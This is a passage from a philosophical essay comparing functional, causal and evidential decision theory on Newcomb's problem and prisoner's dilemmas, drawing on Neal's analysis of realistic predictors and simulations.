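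This suits rough models and psychological profiles well, because a profile can follow the code closely, loosely or not at all. It also explains why nationality doesn't count. But the test has three weaknesses:

- It gives the wrong answer, by FDT's standards, for a stranger across the universe who came to use Fiona's function independently. Like Schwarz's supposition that she is a different kind of agent, it tells her to defect.
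- It comes with the claim that decision theory asks which source code to run. A commenter objected that an agent following a logical decision theory doesn't choose her algorithm, only what her fixed algorithm returns. In the commenter's view, the most useful code to have might not be rational, since a powerful being could reward foolish code.
- A causal theorist can accept the test and still take both boxes. Its author describes FDT as what one gets by using CDT to select source code before the game, and the causal theorist will answer, as she does about early commitments, that the game has already begun.

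### Looking for a match that works

A "pragmatic" version of FDT, proposed in July 2026, gives up on defining sameness in general. Its agent follows four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much it is worth.
2. She looks for processes in the world that probably match her own way of deciding.
3. For each match, she calculates the best response, weighting it by the probability that the match is real. If it isn't, she assumes that the world behaves as CDT says.
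4. She acts on the best match if doing so beats CDT's recommendation. Otherwise she follows CDT.

Two functions match if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one gives the other. MacAskill's two calculators match because switching the signs of one's outputs gives the other's. A match can also be partial, as when two negotiators from the same culture match only in how they respond to a low offer. The agent looks for matches with ordinary methods, such as comparing code, testing two programs on many inputs, or running randomised trials to see whether a predictor is just exploiting a gene. She ignores the US economy because nobody has found a match in it that she could use.

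The proposal retains MacAskill's discontinuity and adds to it. Its agent takes both boxes if the predictor knows only her nationality, usually takes both if the predictor is a shrewd judge of people, and takes one if the predictor simulates her. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is being simulated, she takes one box in the simulation and both in reality.

The advice about the shrewd judge seems to conflict with the third step. At the usual stakes, a 0.1% chance of a real match is enough to justify taking one box, so the agent should take both only if she can hide her intention from the judge or is almost sure that the judge can't read it.

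A larger difficulty is that comparing outputs can't distinguish the gene test from the simulation, because their predictions are always the same. Assigning acts by lottery wouldn't help, since neither method would predict the lottery. The agent would need trials that changed how people decide before anyone predicted their choices. Those trials would amount to the source-code test, which the stranger across the universe would fail again.

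The proposal answers the worry about the economy by replacing MacAskill's question. He asked which processes really would be different if Fiona's function were different. The pragmatic agent asks which matches she can find and use, and on this proposal agents with different abilities will rightly make different choices.

### Predictors that could exist today

Neal approaches the dispute by asking how a predictor could work. Ahmed has called Newcomb's problem science fiction, but Neal replies that a rich and unscrupulous experimenter could stage it now, because EDT and CDT disagree once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%.

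The experimenter sorts people by ordinary facts such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. To find out how often each group takes one box, he stages fake games and lies about the predictor's accuracy. He repeats this with different claimed accuracies until he finds one he can achieve. Then he runs the real games and tells people the predictor's true accuracy.

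Neal wants the predictor to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, which may require some randomness. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55% do. A predictor that always guesses each group's majority choice correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger group, it correctly predicts 77% of both.

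A real experiment came fairly close. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers. No such program existed, and the stakes were about a dollar. Sixty-five percent took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have predicted the choices correctly about 70% of the time, though Neal thinks this overstates its accuracy because they chose the rule after seeing the answers.

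Participants mustn't know too much. In a story by the philosopher Christopher Viger and colleagues, a predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Her classmates all scoff at taking one box, so she can work out that box B is empty. Even an evidential theorist would take both boxes in her place. But few people know which group their brain volume puts them in. Neal proves that an agent who can't tell the groups apart in any relevant way should apply the predictor's overall accuracy to her own case. He admits that private knowledge could undermine this, such as an unusually clever argument she thinks of while deliberating.

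### Neal's case for two boxes

Neal introduces an "impersonal" version of these games to show that people should take both boxes. The predictor makes the same prediction for every adult in Toronto, and fills everyone's box B if most of them would take one box. Participants know that either 80% or 20% of these adults would take one box. Someone who considers herself typical, and initially thinks the two proportions equally likely, becomes 80% confident that box B contains $1 million if she decides to take one box. Under EDT, the expected value of taking one box is $800,000, and that of taking both is $201,000.

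Yet box B is either full for everyone or empty for everyone, so two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers either way, and so one-boxers can't ask them why they aren't rich. One-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers poor because each person treats her own choice as a sign of what most people do.

Neal then returns to individual predictions, imagining a town settled by Norwegians and Italians where a predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor might use church membership lists, library records, restaurant orders or bowling scores. A participant doesn't know which of these it uses, or why they are related to people's choices. Neal argues that she would clearly take both boxes if she learned the explanation, whatever it was, so she should take both without learning it.

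Ahmed rejected a similar argument by the philosopher John Pollock, replying that learning the story changes what an evidential theorist's act is evidence of, so she faces a different problem afterwards. Neal answers that she would then pay for information that would lead her to the same act whatever it turned out to be. He thinks this is plainly irrational, but an evidential theorist who accepts Ahmed's reply has already accepted that consequence.

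Fiona can agree with Neal about bowling scores. She would disagree with him if she learned that other people had reasoned exactly as she does, because that would give her a reason to take one box.

Neal treats ordinary prisoner's dilemmas like the impersonal game. In his example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, each choose between sending the other a million dollars and keeping a thousand. Sue may be a fair guide to what Alice will do, but she is an equally good guide to any other embezzler of the same type. If an experimenter paired such people at random, defectors would average $1,000 more than cooperators. If he paired them within groups, some more cooperative than others, cooperators might do better. Neal would still defect, because players don't choose their groups.

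Neal's voting example shows how much depends on how one describes an algorithm. A voter is both tolerant, which inclines people towards the liberal candidate, and conscientious, which inclines them towards the conservative. She supports the liberal. Her decision about whether to vote is evidence of what other conscientious people will do, and most of them support the conservative. Under EDT, she should therefore stay at home, which Neal finds bizarre. Fiona would have to stay at home for much the same reason if the other conscientious voters ran her algorithm. She can say that they have different goals, so their function receives different inputs. But they do share her algorithm if she describes it more loosely, as the conscientious way of deciding whether to vote.

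### Near-perfect prediction

Neal thinks near-perfect prediction requires a simulation because a choice can depend on small accidents, such as whether the person happens to remember something or whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. The predictor would therefore have to simulate the room as well as the person's thoughts. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and nobody knows whether a good enough one is possible.

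If a simulation of the participant in Newcomb's problem is possible, Neal supposes that she is equally likely to be the original or the simulation, and that she wants the real participant to get the money either way. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the real participant to gain $1,000,000. CDT therefore values taking one box at 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both. This difference doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy.

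If the predictor runs three simulations of the player and follows the majority, she does slightly better by taking one box with a probability of about 0.99983 than by always taking one box. This raises her expected winnings from $1,000,000 to $1,000,000.08. Neal takes the extra eight cents as proof that she shouldn't think of herself and her simulations as one person who must always make the same choice.

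His result holds only if the simulation is conscious and cares about the original. He thinks it would be bizarre for her not to care, since she may be the original. If she doesn't care, CDT recommends taking both boxes as usual.

### What Neal says of FDT

Neal concludes that FDT adds little to CDT. When a predictor simulates the agent, CDT already recommends taking one box, so FDT is superfluous. When a predictor uses categories, FDT perhaps recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, and its proponents can no longer claim that it succeeds where CDT fails. He allows that the two theories could give different recommendations if a simulation might be too detailed to count as statistics but not detailed enough to be conscious, but nobody understands consciousness well enough to say whether such cases exist.

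His argument doesn't cover the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent who cares only about her own payoff and can't tell which twin she is still gets $1,000 more by defecting, whichever one she is. So CDT recommends defecting and FDT recommends cooperating, and uncertainty about simulations doesn't make them agree.

Neal also considers whether FDT might recommend taking one box even when the predictor uses categories. The predictor learned from earlier participants, who also had decision functions. If Fiona imagines her function returning a different output, perhaps she should also imagine that some of them chose differently. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical" and does not pursue it.

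It is less far-fetched if some of those participants really did follow FDT. Suppose the predictor fills box B with a probability equal to the share of one-boxers in Fiona's category, and a fraction f of the people in that category ran her function. If that function had returned "one box" instead of "both boxes", the probability would have been higher by f. Taking one box is therefore better if f × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means f must exceed 0.1%. No earlier participant had exactly Fiona's beliefs and observations, so if only identical inputs count, f is zero and she should take both boxes. But f could easily be above 0.1% if people who reasoned in roughly the same way also count, and then she should take one.
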